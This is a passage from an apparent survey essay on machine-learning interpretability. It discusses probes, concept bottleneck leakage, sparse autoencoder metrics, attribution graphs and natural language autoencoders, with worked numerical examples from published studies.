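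Both results check the method against a known answer. Cranmer and colleagues also applied it to simulations of dark matter, the invisible material that makes up most of the mass in the universe, and obtained a previously unknown formula. It estimates how dense the matter is around a clump of dark matter from the mass, distance and speed of the clump's neighbours. When they left the densest fifth of the clumps out of the training data and tested on those, the formula's average error was about 0.09 and the network's was 0.14. The formula had left out some of what the network learned that didn't generalise.

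The result is striking because a simplified version of a model usually performs worse than the original. But the formula describes simulations, so it still needs to be tested against astronomical observations, and it contains several fitted constants whose physical meaning is unclear.

The design of the networks also helped a lot. Their messages pass between pairs of particles and add up at each particle, much as forces do, and Lemos and colleagues built Newton's second and third laws of motion into their network. These studies show that people can read a law from a network designed to store it in a familiar form, but they give little reason to expect the same law in a network that can store what it learns in any form.

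Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested such a network in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in millions of simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet, using only a small number of examples. A model that already organised its knowledge around Newton's law,

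F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them, should have needed very few examples to get the rest right. The transformer did badly. When the researchers fitted a formula to its predicted forces, they got strange expressions that had little to do with gravity, and these changed depending on which solar systems they used.

Vafa and colleagues' explanation is that the transformer had learned rules of thumb that work for the task it was trained on but don't add up to a law of physics, even an unfamiliar one. A planet on an elliptical path will stay on it, so a model can continue the orbit by working out the ellipse without representing a force. Similarly, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them.

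Their test is indirect, since it measures what the model learns easily from a few new examples and doesn't search its activations for a force. A cleverer search might still find one. But the result is a good reason not to assume that an accurate scientific model must contain a discovery. The model may have learned many useful shortcuts instead, in which case even a perfect account of its insides would only list them.

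### Proofs that people can read without opening the model

AI's big results in mathematics and theoretical computer science in 2026 came from what models wrote, not from researchers looking inside them. In October, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The hypothesis held that the time any method needs to solve a problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially with n, the number of variables. In 3-SAT, each variable has to be set to true or false so that a long list of simple conditions all hold. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation, and an internal Claude model found the core of it without human input.

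A refutation of this kind consists of a step-by-step method that beats the supposed limit and a proof that the method works. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's refutation came with a version that a computer had checked line by line, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

The simpler proofs matter more here than the computer check. A computer can confirm that every step of a proof is valid even if no person understands why the argument works, but to shorten a proof, someone normally has to see which parts are necessary. Nobody had managed to refute the hypothesis before, but once people saw the argument, they could follow it and improve on it. This suggests that at least some superhuman results don't depend on concepts that people can't grasp.

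There are two reasons to be careful about generalizing from this. First, mathematics favors results that people can follow. A model has to write its proof in existing notation or in terms it defines, so an insight that nobody could put into words would never appear as a proof. Second, a model that reads medical images or blood samples faces no such filter, and it can be right about a patient without being able to give any reason.

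A finished proof also doesn't show how the model found it. Something in the network favoured the steps that led to a proof over a huge number of others. As with move 37, people can follow the steps without knowing when to take similar ones. Mathematicians could test how much they have learned by applying the ideas in the 3-SAT proofs to problems the model hasn't solved. If they keep succeeding, they have probably learned the useful concepts from the proofs alone. If the model keeps finding arguments that they can follow but never anticipate, it would be worth looking inside it for whatever guides the search.

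## Do methods that start from a list of human concepts miss everything else?

Researchers who look inside a network often start with a list of concepts, as they did when they probed AlphaZero for king safety. The list makes the search much easier, but these methods can identify only the concepts on it and, at best, show that something is missing from it.

### Three ways to use a list

Network dissection labels neurons in image networks. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used a collection of photographs with labels for 1,197 objects, parts, textures, colours and other visual concepts, each matching an English word. For each neuron, they marked the areas of the photographs where its activity was in its top 0.5%. They then compared these areas with the labelled areas for each concept:

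IoU = area in both / area in either

IoU stands for "intersection over union". If a neuron marks 100 pixels, the label "lamp" covers 150, and they share 50, the score is 50/200 = 0.25. A neuron counts as a detector for its highest-scoring label if that score is above 0.04. This is a low threshold, since an overlap of ten pixels would be enough in this example.

Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron will score badly if it matches a human concept missing from the collection. Among neurons that people could interpret, their human raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer of the network AlexNet but only 37% in the first, where the collection had too few suitable colours and textures. For the same first-layer neurons, raters accepted 82% of the descriptions that people had written.

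A concept activation vector tests whether a concept affects the output. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, start with the direction that a linear probe finds for a concept such as "striped", scaled to length 1, and call it v. They then calculate how the network's score for a class such as "zebra" would respond to a small step in that direction:

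S = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the activation for photograph x, h turns the activation into the zebra score, and the gradient ∇h lists how fast the score changes with each entry of f(x). If the gradient is (2, 1, 0) and v is (0.6, 0.8, 0), then S = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so a step of 0.01 towards "striped" raises the zebra score by about 0.02. The concept's overall score is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive. Even a random set of photographs produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random photographs for comparison. They keep a concept only if its score differs consistently from 0.5.

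The concept doesn't need a name, but as with any probe, somebody must already have it in mind to collect the examples.

A concept bottleneck model builds a list of human concepts into the network. One part predicts the listed concepts from the input, and another predicts the answer from those concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, explains that training usually reduces errors in both. Users can also correct a concept, so a radiologist could mark bone spurs as present in an X-ray and see how the model's answer changes.

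### Red, round and something else

Suppose a network accepts an apple if at least two of three things are true: it is red, it is round, and its skin has a faint texture that nobody has a word for. Each is true of half of all apples, independently of the others.

A researcher probes the network for "red" and "round" and finds both with perfect accuracy. Concept activation vectors show that both raise the network's score. The researcher correctly reports that the network uses redness and roundness. But half of all apples are red or round but not both, and for these the texture alone determines the network's output. The probe results don't show this, and adding more words to the list would reveal it only if one of them happened to match the texture.

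### A probe can find a concept that the network doesn't need

These methods can also mislead researchers about the concepts that are on the list, partly because a powerful probe can learn a task by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they also trained probes to predict a random category that they had assigned to each word and kept the same wherever it appeared. ELMo can't have learned these categories, so a probe can only get them right by memorising which word has which category. A trustworthy probe should do well on the real task and badly on this control task.

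| Probe | Real categories | Random categories | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes do equally well on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorise almost anything, so its high score is weak evidence about ELMo.

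A control task tests only the probe, so it can't show whether the network uses the concept. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense couldn't help. In one network design, a probe could still tell past from present tense with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on mixed tenses. Much of this information probably came from the ready-made word vectors that the networks started with. When the same design started from random vectors, the probe's accuracy was only 61%, where guessing would give 50%.

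Researchers can also erase the direction that a probe finds and see whether the network performs worse. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, did this with small transformers that learned to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could partly recover how many brackets were open, but erasing that information didn't reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the network's attention to the most recently opened bracket lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random connection. Other interventions suggested that the erased directions help guide this attention, so the network may use them even though it doesn't need them.

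A network can also rely on information that a probe can't read well. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image networks that count objects. In the early layers, the answer depends on the parts of the image that contain objects, but probes are poor at reading the total from those parts. So a probe can miss something important even when the right concept is on the list.

### Similar concepts and different photographs

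A probe can also mix a listed concept with a related one. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it criticises it, and let N be the same for the food. Suppose one probe outputs T and another outputs T + 0.5N. The second gives 1 or 1.5 to reviews that praise the service and 0 or 0.5 to reviews that criticise it, so it separates the two groups as accurately as the first, even though its output also depends on the food.

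Klein (2026) found in *Decodability Is Not Validity* that a probe trained to detect one concept can also respond to another that usually accompanied it in the training data. Klein trained probes on reviews in which opinions of the food and service agreed 90% of the time, then tested them on reviews that people had edited to change only the opinion of the food. Nine probes of a Qwen model had practically the same accuracy, but the edits shifted their "service" scores by 54% to 83% of the gap between the scores for good and bad service. The consistent shift mostly disappeared when Klein trained the probes on reviews in which the two opinions were unrelated.

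The choice of labelled photographs can matter just as much. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) applied network dissection to one network with two different photo collections. Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different labels, including one labelled "pool table" with one collection and "horse" with the other. For 32 concepts, the concept activation vectors from the two collections had an average cosine similarity of only 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Each vector identified its concept fairly well within its own collection, so good accuracy didn't mean that the two vectors represented the same thing.

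Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that many of the concepts used in explanations were harder for a network to learn than the classes they were meant to explain. One explanation of "bathroom" relied on toilets, showers, countertops, bathtubs and screen doors, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. This casts doubt on the idea that the network first recognises these objects and then infers the room from them.

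A much longer list would be harder for people to use. With eight concepts to look for, people recognised about 72% of those present in an image, but with 32 they recognised only 57%. Most participants wanted no more than 32 concepts, while existing methods often use hundreds.

### Extra information in named concepts

A bottleneck model may not avoid these problems, even though its answer has to pass through the listed concepts. Its concept predictions can contain more information than their names suggest, which researchers call leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed all the fours and fives, then trained a model to predict whether each remaining digit was a four and whether it was a five. A second model saw only these two predictions and had to say whether the digit was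 odd or even.

The true answer to both concept questions was always "no", so the second model should have done no better than guessing, but it was right 69% of the time. Small differences between the predicted probabilities carried information about the digit's shape. For example, a nine might look slightly more like a four than a zero does.

Another of their experiments has the same structure as the apple example. The answer is yes if at least two of three independent properties are present, but the model has named outputs for only two of them. An ordinary network given the true values of those two properties reached an area under the curve of 0.875, while the bottleneck model reached 0.999. The bottleneck model had passed on nearly all the useful information about the third property through the outputs named after the other two. Someone reading "red: 0.8" in such a model would wrongly think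 the number described only the apple's colour.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as any accuracy above the maximum that the true concepts allow. For the apples, redness and roundness allow 75%, because they determine the answer in half the cases and the model has to guess the rest. A bottleneck with 99% accuracy would have 24 percentage points of leakage.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes how hard bottlenecks reduce the problem by passing on only "yes" or "no" for each concept. That would work for the missing fours and fives, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts can reveal a lot about a digit. Some newer designs look better. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports no sign of leakage in two tests of its own design.

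A low leakage score isn't always a good sign, though. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs and found that one scored near zero because it predicted the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. Even a bottleneck with no leakage is at a disadvantage if the list is incomplete, because it has to make its decisions without the missing concept.

### Measuring the gap and leaving room for it

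Researchers can at least check whether a list is complete. Espinosa Zarlenga credits this idea to Yeh and colleagues (2020) and expresses it as

I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0

This means that once you know the concepts C, the input X tells you nothing more about the answer Y. For the apples, the missing information is 0.5 bits, since half the decisions are still a coin toss after you know the colour and shape. A simple completeness score uses accuracy instead:

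(accuracy from the list − chance) / (network's accuracy − chance)

For the apples, the score is (75 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.5. The researcher who found only "red" and "round" would know that something important was missing, but not what. The score can also be too high. If the researcher used leaky probabilities instead of true yes-or-no values, redness and roundness could appear to explain nearly everything. An unnamed concept that usually occurs with a named one would also be easy to miss.

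Another remedy is to add a residual channel, unlabelled numbers that can carry whatever the list leaves out. Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on bird photographs with a deliberately incomplete list of 22 concepts. A bottleneck with very little leakage identified 47.6% of the birds correctly, while a model with 500 extra unlabelled numbers identified 73.3% and predicted the concepts almost as accurately.

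Such a model might ignore its named concepts. To prevent this, Espinosa Zarlenga also trained it to give the right answer when someone replaces its concept predictions with the true values. It then responded well to corrections. For each species, its five most important inputs included on average 4.3 of the five that mattered most to the low-leakage model, compared with 2.0 without the extra training.

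This is good evidence that the model uses the named concepts in a similar way, but the gain of 26 percentage points still depends on information that nobody has described. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a partial explanation is better than a much less accurate model, which is reasonable if users know that the explanation is partial. The extra numbers may also fail to isolate the missing concept. When Mahinpei and colleagues added one unlabelled output to their model that lacked the third property, the output didn't consistently match that property and sometimes contained information about the other two.

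### Are autoencoders better for discovery?

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list of concepts. Peng and colleagues argue that researchers should use it mainly to discover concepts they haven't specified in advance, such as what makes people engage with a headline, rather than to detect known ones, such as whether a text mentions dogs. In one study they describe, Movva and colleagues trained an autoencoder on headlines, picked the latents that predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than alternatives such as asking a language model directly.

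Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) addressed the first kind of question in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They trained probes on a model's activations or on an autoencoder's latents for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. The probes trained on latents beat those trained on activations on only 2.2% of the tasks. They also gave no overall advantage when examples were scarce, when one answer was much more common than the other, or when some labels were wrong.

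These results are compatible. An autoencoder loses some information when it rebuilds an activation, so a probe trained on labelled examples does better with the original activation. Researchers who don't have a concept in mind have no labelled examples to train a probe on, but an autoencoder's latents at least give them candidates. An unreliable latent also does less harm in discovery. If a latent leads researchers to suspect that headlines about protests get more engagement, they can label the headlines and test the idea without the latent.

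The division isn't perfect, because simple probes can discover things too. Kantamneni and colleagues studied a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, and found that an autoencoder latent for punctuation could often distinguish the two. This led them to notice a flaw in the dataset, which was that the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop. They found the same clue by checking which words and symbols in other text most activated an ordinary probe. The autoencoder still has an advantage, because it can provide many separate clues, while a single probe combines them into one direction.

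Peng and colleagues also use "unknown" in a weaker sense than "unnamed". They explain that a researcher may know the concept of surprise well without knowing that it predicts clicks. Their examples are therefore good evidence that autoencoders can show where familiar concepts are unexpectedly predictive, but not that they can find concepts people lack.

### How labels bring the bias back

The autoencoder doesn't need a list of human concepts, but its latents still have to be labelled in human words, which makes concepts that people lack especially hard to find. Peng and colleagues treat a concept as something that can be described in ordinary language, so a latent that nobody can describe can't become one of their hypotheses, however well it predicts engagement.

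The labeller may also choose a familiar description that is wrong, as with the "coff" feature. In Kantamneni and colleagues' study, one latent identified places in Italy very well, with an area under the curve of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another, labelled "mentions of living rooms", worked almost perfectly in English but wasn't active at all on the French translation. Hewitt and colleagues warn that researchers are biased towards finding human-like concepts in networks, and a plausible label gives them little reason to keep looking.

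An autoencoder might find all three features of the apple network, and the researcher might still explain one of them wrongly. If most apples with the faint texture in the labeller's sample happened to be ripe, the labeller would probably call the third feature "ripe". The researcher could catch this mistake by testing the label on unripe apples with the texture and ripe apples without it. If no label passed, the researcher could refer to the latent by number and measure how much worse the network sorts apples without it.

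## How much of a model's computation do features with human names explain?

The apple network has only three features, so it is easy to say how much of its behaviour the two named ones explain. For a language model with millions of features, "how much" could mean several things. Researchers can measure the share of features that have labels, the share of variation in activations that a dictionary reproduces, the share of performance the model keeps when it runs on the reproduced activations, or the share of causal paths that they can trace. The same model can score very well on one of these measures and badly on another.

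Counting labels is the easiest method and the least informative. Cammarata's audit found one main function for about 90% of neuron poles, but that figure gives equal weight to poles that hardly affect the output and poles that affect nearly every word. If researchers label 900 of 1,000 latents and the other 100 are active almost all the time, the labels could cover less than half of what the model does.

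### A dictionary can score 99.96% and miss a third

The fraction of variance explained measures how well a dictionary rebuilds activations:

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is the activation, ĥ is the rebuilt version, and h̄ is the average activation. If the average squared distance from h is 50 to h̄ and 5 to ĥ, the score is 1 − 5/50 = 0.9.

This score treats all variation as equally important, which is a problem in language models. A few entries of an activation can take enormous values on a few tokens, often the first one in a text. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that these values make a single direction account for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models they tested. If the share is 99%, a dictionary that reproduces that direction perfectly but misses a third of the remaining variance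 still scores 99.67%. Their autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the main direction.

The same problem affects which latents look important. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much worse the model's predictions get without them. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in a second autoencoder trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. An autoencoder can split the dominant direction among several latents in many ways, and each training run produces a different split. A researcher who named only the top-ranked latents could therefore end up naming mostly artefacts.

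Delisle and Tan fixed much of this by handling the main direction separately. In Qwen-2.5-7B, this reduced the error on everything else by about a third, but roughly 22% remained unexplained. In the other models they tested, the error fell by less than 5%.

### Why 97% recovered can still be a much weaker model

A reconstruction can also be accurate in ways that don't matter to the model, so researchers put it back into the model and measure the loss, the average next-token penalty −log P. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the standard formula for the share of loss recovered:

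(loss with the activation removed − loss with the reconstruction) / (loss with the activation removed − loss of the intact model)

A score of 1 means the reconstruction works as well as the original activation, and 0 means it works no better than setting every entry of the activation to zero. Suppose the loss is 3.0 for the intact model, 12.0 with the layer's activation set to zero and 3.3 with the reconstruction. The score is then (12.0 − 3.3) / (12.0 − 3.0) ≈ 0.97.

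The score is nearly perfect mostly because the baseline is so bad. Removing a whole activation wipes out almost everything the model has computed so far, so even a poor reconstruction does far better. If removal had raised the loss only to 4.0, the same reconstruction would have scored 70%. A rise of 0.3 is also large for a language model, since it means the model gives the correct next token about 26% less probability, as a geometric average over tokens.

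Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, suggested comparing the damaged model with a weaker one instead. They trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. It recovered 98.2% of the loss, but GPT-4 running on the reconstruction predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. A score of 98.2% can therefore hide a large gap in computing power. The 10% figure doesn't mean that the autoencoder captured only a tenth of what GPT-4 had learned, because the loss improves more and more slowly as computing power increases.

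Autoencoders have improved, and the GPT-4 figure is now mainly of historical interest. Delisle and Tan's correction reduced the damage to a model's predictions by up to 44% with the same number of active latents. But the baseline problem remains, so readers can learn little about how good the resulting model is from a paper that reports only the percentage recovered.

### What the dictionary fails to rebuild

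Named features may not explain all of a model's computation, either because the dictionary does not fully reconstruct the activations or because the labels do not correctly describe the features in the dictionary.

Researchers sometimes call the first loss "dark matter". Gao and colleagues found that their errors fitted a curve that levels off above zero as the number of latents grows, which suggests that some of the error would remain in a dictionary of any size. A dictionary too small to have entries for rare concepts may therefore explain only part of the loss.

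In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) looked for structure in what remains, using autoencoders for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. For each token, they tried to predict the error h − ĥ from h with a linear formula. The formula predicted about half of the error on average, although the share ranged from 15% to 72% across autoencoders. It would have failed if the errors were random noise. The tokens that a small autoencoder rebuilt badly were also mostly the ones that a large autoencoder rebuilt badly.

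Engels and colleagues think that the predictable half contains most of the ordinary features that the dictionary hasn't learned yet. In the middle layers, the unpredictable half stayed roughly the same size when dictionaries grew but the number of active latents stayed fixed. The researchers also trained new autoencoders on each half and found small differences. The one for the unpredictable half left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable half, and its latents were about five percentage points harder to label. Restoring the unpredictable half reduced the model's loss roughly in proportion to that half's size, so it contributes to the model's performance.

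So some of the residue may not be a sum of separate directions, and a larger dictionary of this kind would not find features to name in that part. The concepts involved can still be familiar. For example, a method that looks for straight directions can do a bad job of reconstructing the circle that a model uses to represent the days of the week.

### What the labels fail to say

A perfect dictionary could still consist of latents that nobody understands. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced scoring by simulation, which measures how well a label describes a feature. One copy of GPT-4 writes a short explanation of a neuron. Another copy is given only that explanation and some further text, and predicts how active the neuron will be on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity. *Automatically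 Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that researchers later used a similar approach for autoencoder latents in Claude 3 Sonnet.

The score depends heavily on the test text. Bills and colleagues found a neuron that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". Suppose the explanation is "the word *stop*". In a ten-word sample where "stop" appears only once, after "don't", the correlation is 1. If another of the ten words is a "stop" that doesn't activate the neuron, the correlation falls to 0.67. In a long text where nine out of ten uses of "stop" don't activate the neuron, it is about 0.32.

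Most scores were low, even on text that included the passages that activated each neuron most strongly. According to OpenAI's summary of the project, just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or about 0.3%, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited the explanations that GPT-4 had scored highest. Their precision was only 0.64, meaning that the neuron was inactive in about a third of the places where the explanation implied activity.

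Researchers can raise the score by choosing what to explain. The course notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describe how Bills and colleagues started from random directions in one layer and adjusted each to fit its explanation better. The average score rose to 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the neurons in that layer. This shows that the layer contains directions with good labels, but not that the model uses them.

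Bills and colleagues also proposed a test that comes closer to measuring what a label captures of the computation. They replaced a neuron's real activity with the simulated activity and calculated

1 − (change in the model's output with simulated activity) / (change with the neuron held at its average)

This test takes so much computing power that they ran it less often and relied mostly on the correlation. It also covers only one neuron at a time, so it can't show what happens when a model has to run on thousands of labels at once.

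### Running one layer of a model on English descriptions

*Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tried this on Pythia 160M, a small language model. It replaced the sixth layer's block of neurons with a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts a block's output from the block's input, so it can take the block's place. The transcoder had 32,768 latents, of which 32 were active on each token.

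A language model wrote a one-sentence explanation of each latent. Another model, Llama 3 8B, was then given each explanation with a piece of text and predicted, on a scale from 0 to 10, how active the latent should be on the last token. Paulo and Belrose replaced the real activity with these predictions, kept the 32 strongest, and ran the rest of Pythia's computation from there. Testing 10,000 pieces of text this way took about 327 million predictions.

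Llama predicted activity far too often, so the researchers adjusted its predictions for each latent to match how often that latent is really active. For instance, if a latent is active on one token in a thousand, only the top 0.1% of Llama's predictions for it stay above zero.

| What runs in place of the sixth block | Pythia's loss afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| The transcoder with its real activity | Like a Pythia trained on about 25% of the data |
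| Activity predicted from explanations, corrected | Like a Pythia trained on 10–15% of the data |
| Nothing (output set to zero) | About the same as with corrected predictions |
| Activity predicted from explanations, uncorrected | Like a barely trained Pythia |

The explanations did hardly any better than removing the block. When Paulo and Belrose replaced a random subset of the latents, the result was worse than setting those latents to zero. Starting with the latents whose explanations scored best did less harm. They got similar results with a sparse autoencoder on the same layer.

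The main reason is that the explanations are too vague about when a latent is *inactive*. Almost 32,768 latents are inactive on each token, so even if Llama correctly recognised 99% of them, it would still produce more than 320 false alarms, ten for every latent that is really active. Llama actually recognised around 80%, which means more than 6,000 false alarms per token. The correction removes most of these, but also many of the correct predictions.

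Passing this test is much harder than giving someone a useful idea of what a feature does. "Legal language" may be a helpful label, but in a contract it could fit hundreds of latents, only a few of which would be active on a given word. The failure also depends partly on the set-up. Llama 3 8B is small and old by now, and each explanation was a single sentence. The correction was also imperfect, and when Paulo and Belrose used a better estimate of the real activity, the rewritten model beat the one without the block. Repeating the test with a current model and longer explanations would show how much of the failure came from Llama and how much from trying to describe a latent in one sentence.

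Gao and colleagues had tried something similar in GPT-2 with patterns of words instead of English sentences. A pattern might be a short phrase with a gap that any word can fill. The patterns preserved more of GPT-2's performance than pairs of neighbouring words did. They are precise but can describe only simple features, so we can't infer from this result how much performance better English explanations would preserve.

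### Error terms in attribution graphs

The last way of counting follows causes through the model. An attribution graph shows which features influenced which others on the way to a particular output, as in the study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. To build these graphs, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025) train transcoders whose features can contribute to all later layers, and use them in place of the model's neurons. On prompts where an 18-layer test model was right but not very confident, the version built from transcoders chose the same next token half the time.

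To study one prompt, researchers add a correction to each layer so that it matches the original model exactly. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes. An error node influences later features, but the graph does not show what produced it.

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Completeness is the share of influence on each feature or output that comes from other features or the prompt, with more weight for nodes that matter more to the answer. The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the answer without any contribution from an error node.

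| Transcoders in the graph | Average path length | Completeness | Replacement score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Features contribute to all later layers | 2.3 steps | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Features contribute to one layer only | 3.7 steps | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The scores are for a single example prompt, but they show how a small gap at each step can leave most of a long path unexplained. If features explain 80% of the influence at each step, they explain 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of a two-step path and 41% of a four-step path. The same rough calculation with the path lengths in the table gives 0.60 and 0.40, close to the real replacement scores.

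Averages also obscure cases where the features explain almost nothing. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude refused a request, written with scrambled spelling, for malware. Nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what led to the refusal.

Newer transcoders still leave much of a model's computation unexplained. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained about 1.2 million features on Qwen3-8B-Base and left 27% of the variance in the outputs of its blocks unexplained. When they gave every layer an equal number of active features, the unexplained share was under 4% in the last layer but over 40% in layers 15 to 19. Letting the hardest layers use more features reduced that by less than two percentage points. They excluded tokens with extreme activations, so a few huge values are less likely to have made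 the fit look better than it is. Ameisen and colleagues reported an error of 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million features. The models and dictionaries differ too much for these results to show a trend, but the middle layers are clearly harder to explain, and they may be where a model does much of its abstract work.

Even a graph without error nodes could leave out the most interesting step, because the method doesn't explain why attention heads bring in information from one place and not another. Given three possible dates for the end of the Second World War, Claude correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to a feature that marks the correct option, but didn't show how Claude identified 1945 as correct.

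The scores also don't depend on whether anyone can name the features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) points out that a graph built from all of a model's own neurons has a replacement score of 1, since it replaces nothing. Ameisen and colleagues describe most of their labels as much too coarse. For example, they found many features that seemed to mean "say *during*", but when they wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during", no single feature was active on all twelve.

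Cutting nodes from a graph to make it more readable also makes it less complete. One graph for an acronym had a completeness of 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 when cut to 55 nodes, and 0.58 when cut to 27.

### Does a circuit explain the task or only the example?

A graph covers one prompt, while researchers usually want to know how a model does a whole task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether the parts of a model that matter for one example also matter for others. They used five models and six tasks, including addition, logic puzzles and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of parts with the largest estimated effect on the answer. They defined the task's circuit as the parts selected in at least half of the examples.

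They first calculated how much of each example's selection belonged to the task's circuit. Then they switched off each circuit and compared the drop in accuracy on its own task with the average drop from switching off the other tasks' circuits.

| Parts | Typical share of an example's selection in the task's circuit | Extra drop from switching off the task's own circuit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention heads and whole blocks of neurons | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
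| Individual neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

The same large parts recur across examples, but they matter about equally for every task, so they don't explain how the model does addition specifically. The neurons are far more specific to a task but vary a lot between examples. In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani also tested sparse autoencoder latents, which were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

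Some of this variation is probably real. Two science questions can require completely different facts, and Claude uses different features for sums with different last digits. The selection method also matters. Li and Subramani estimated the effects in a second way and compared the resulting circuit with the first one for the same task. The large parts of the two circuits had an overlap of 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, lower than the 0.56 for circuits of two different tasks under the first method. Naming every feature in one graph therefore explains one answer, and the share explained may not carry over to the next question or to another way of drawing the graph.

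### Which number answers the question?

These percentages can't be combined into one because they are shares of different things, such as 90% of neurons and 73% of variance. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues that interpretability has no universal way to evaluate explanations, and that accuracy and simplicity are separate virtues. A list of all the neurons is perfectly accurate but too long to understand, while a graph with 27 nodes is readable but leaves a lot out. Any percentage therefore depends on the test text, the baseline, and how long an explanation people will accept.

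The rewriting test of Paulo and Belrose is the best measure of how much named features explain. It gives more weight to features that the model relies on, and it counts both what the dictionary misses and what the labels miss. Other measures are better for narrower questions, such as attribution graphs for explaining a single answer, or the amount of an activation that a model can rebuild from a free-text description for judging that description. Researchers should report the result of a rewriting test as the amount of training that would produce an equally good model, as Gao and colleagues proposed, because the percentage of loss recovered depends so much on the baseline.

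By this measure, one-sentence explanations captured almost none of the computation in one layer of one small model. That figure reflects both weak explanations and features that may have no good explanation. To isolate the effect of weak explanations, researchers could predict only the named latents from their explanations and leave the unnamed ones at their real values. Any damage would then come from the explanations. They could also measure how much the model depends on unnamed features by setting only those latents to zero in the transcoder.

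## Can a model's internal states be translated into ordinary language?

The rewriting test gave each latent its own one-sentence label. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a system, built at Anthropic, that skips the latents and describes a whole activation in a few paragraphs. Its output is much easier to read than a list of latents, but it isn't always true.

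### From activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation h in the place where the vector for a word would normally go, along with an instruction to describe it. It writes a text z of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, reads only this text and outputs a vector R(z). Training tries to make this vector as close as possible to the original activation:

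loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The average covers many activations and the texts that the verbalizer writes for them.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, which adjusts it after each error so that its output moves closer to h. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, because its output is words, which can't be adjusted by small amounts. In the versions for open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that lead to the smallest errors more likely.

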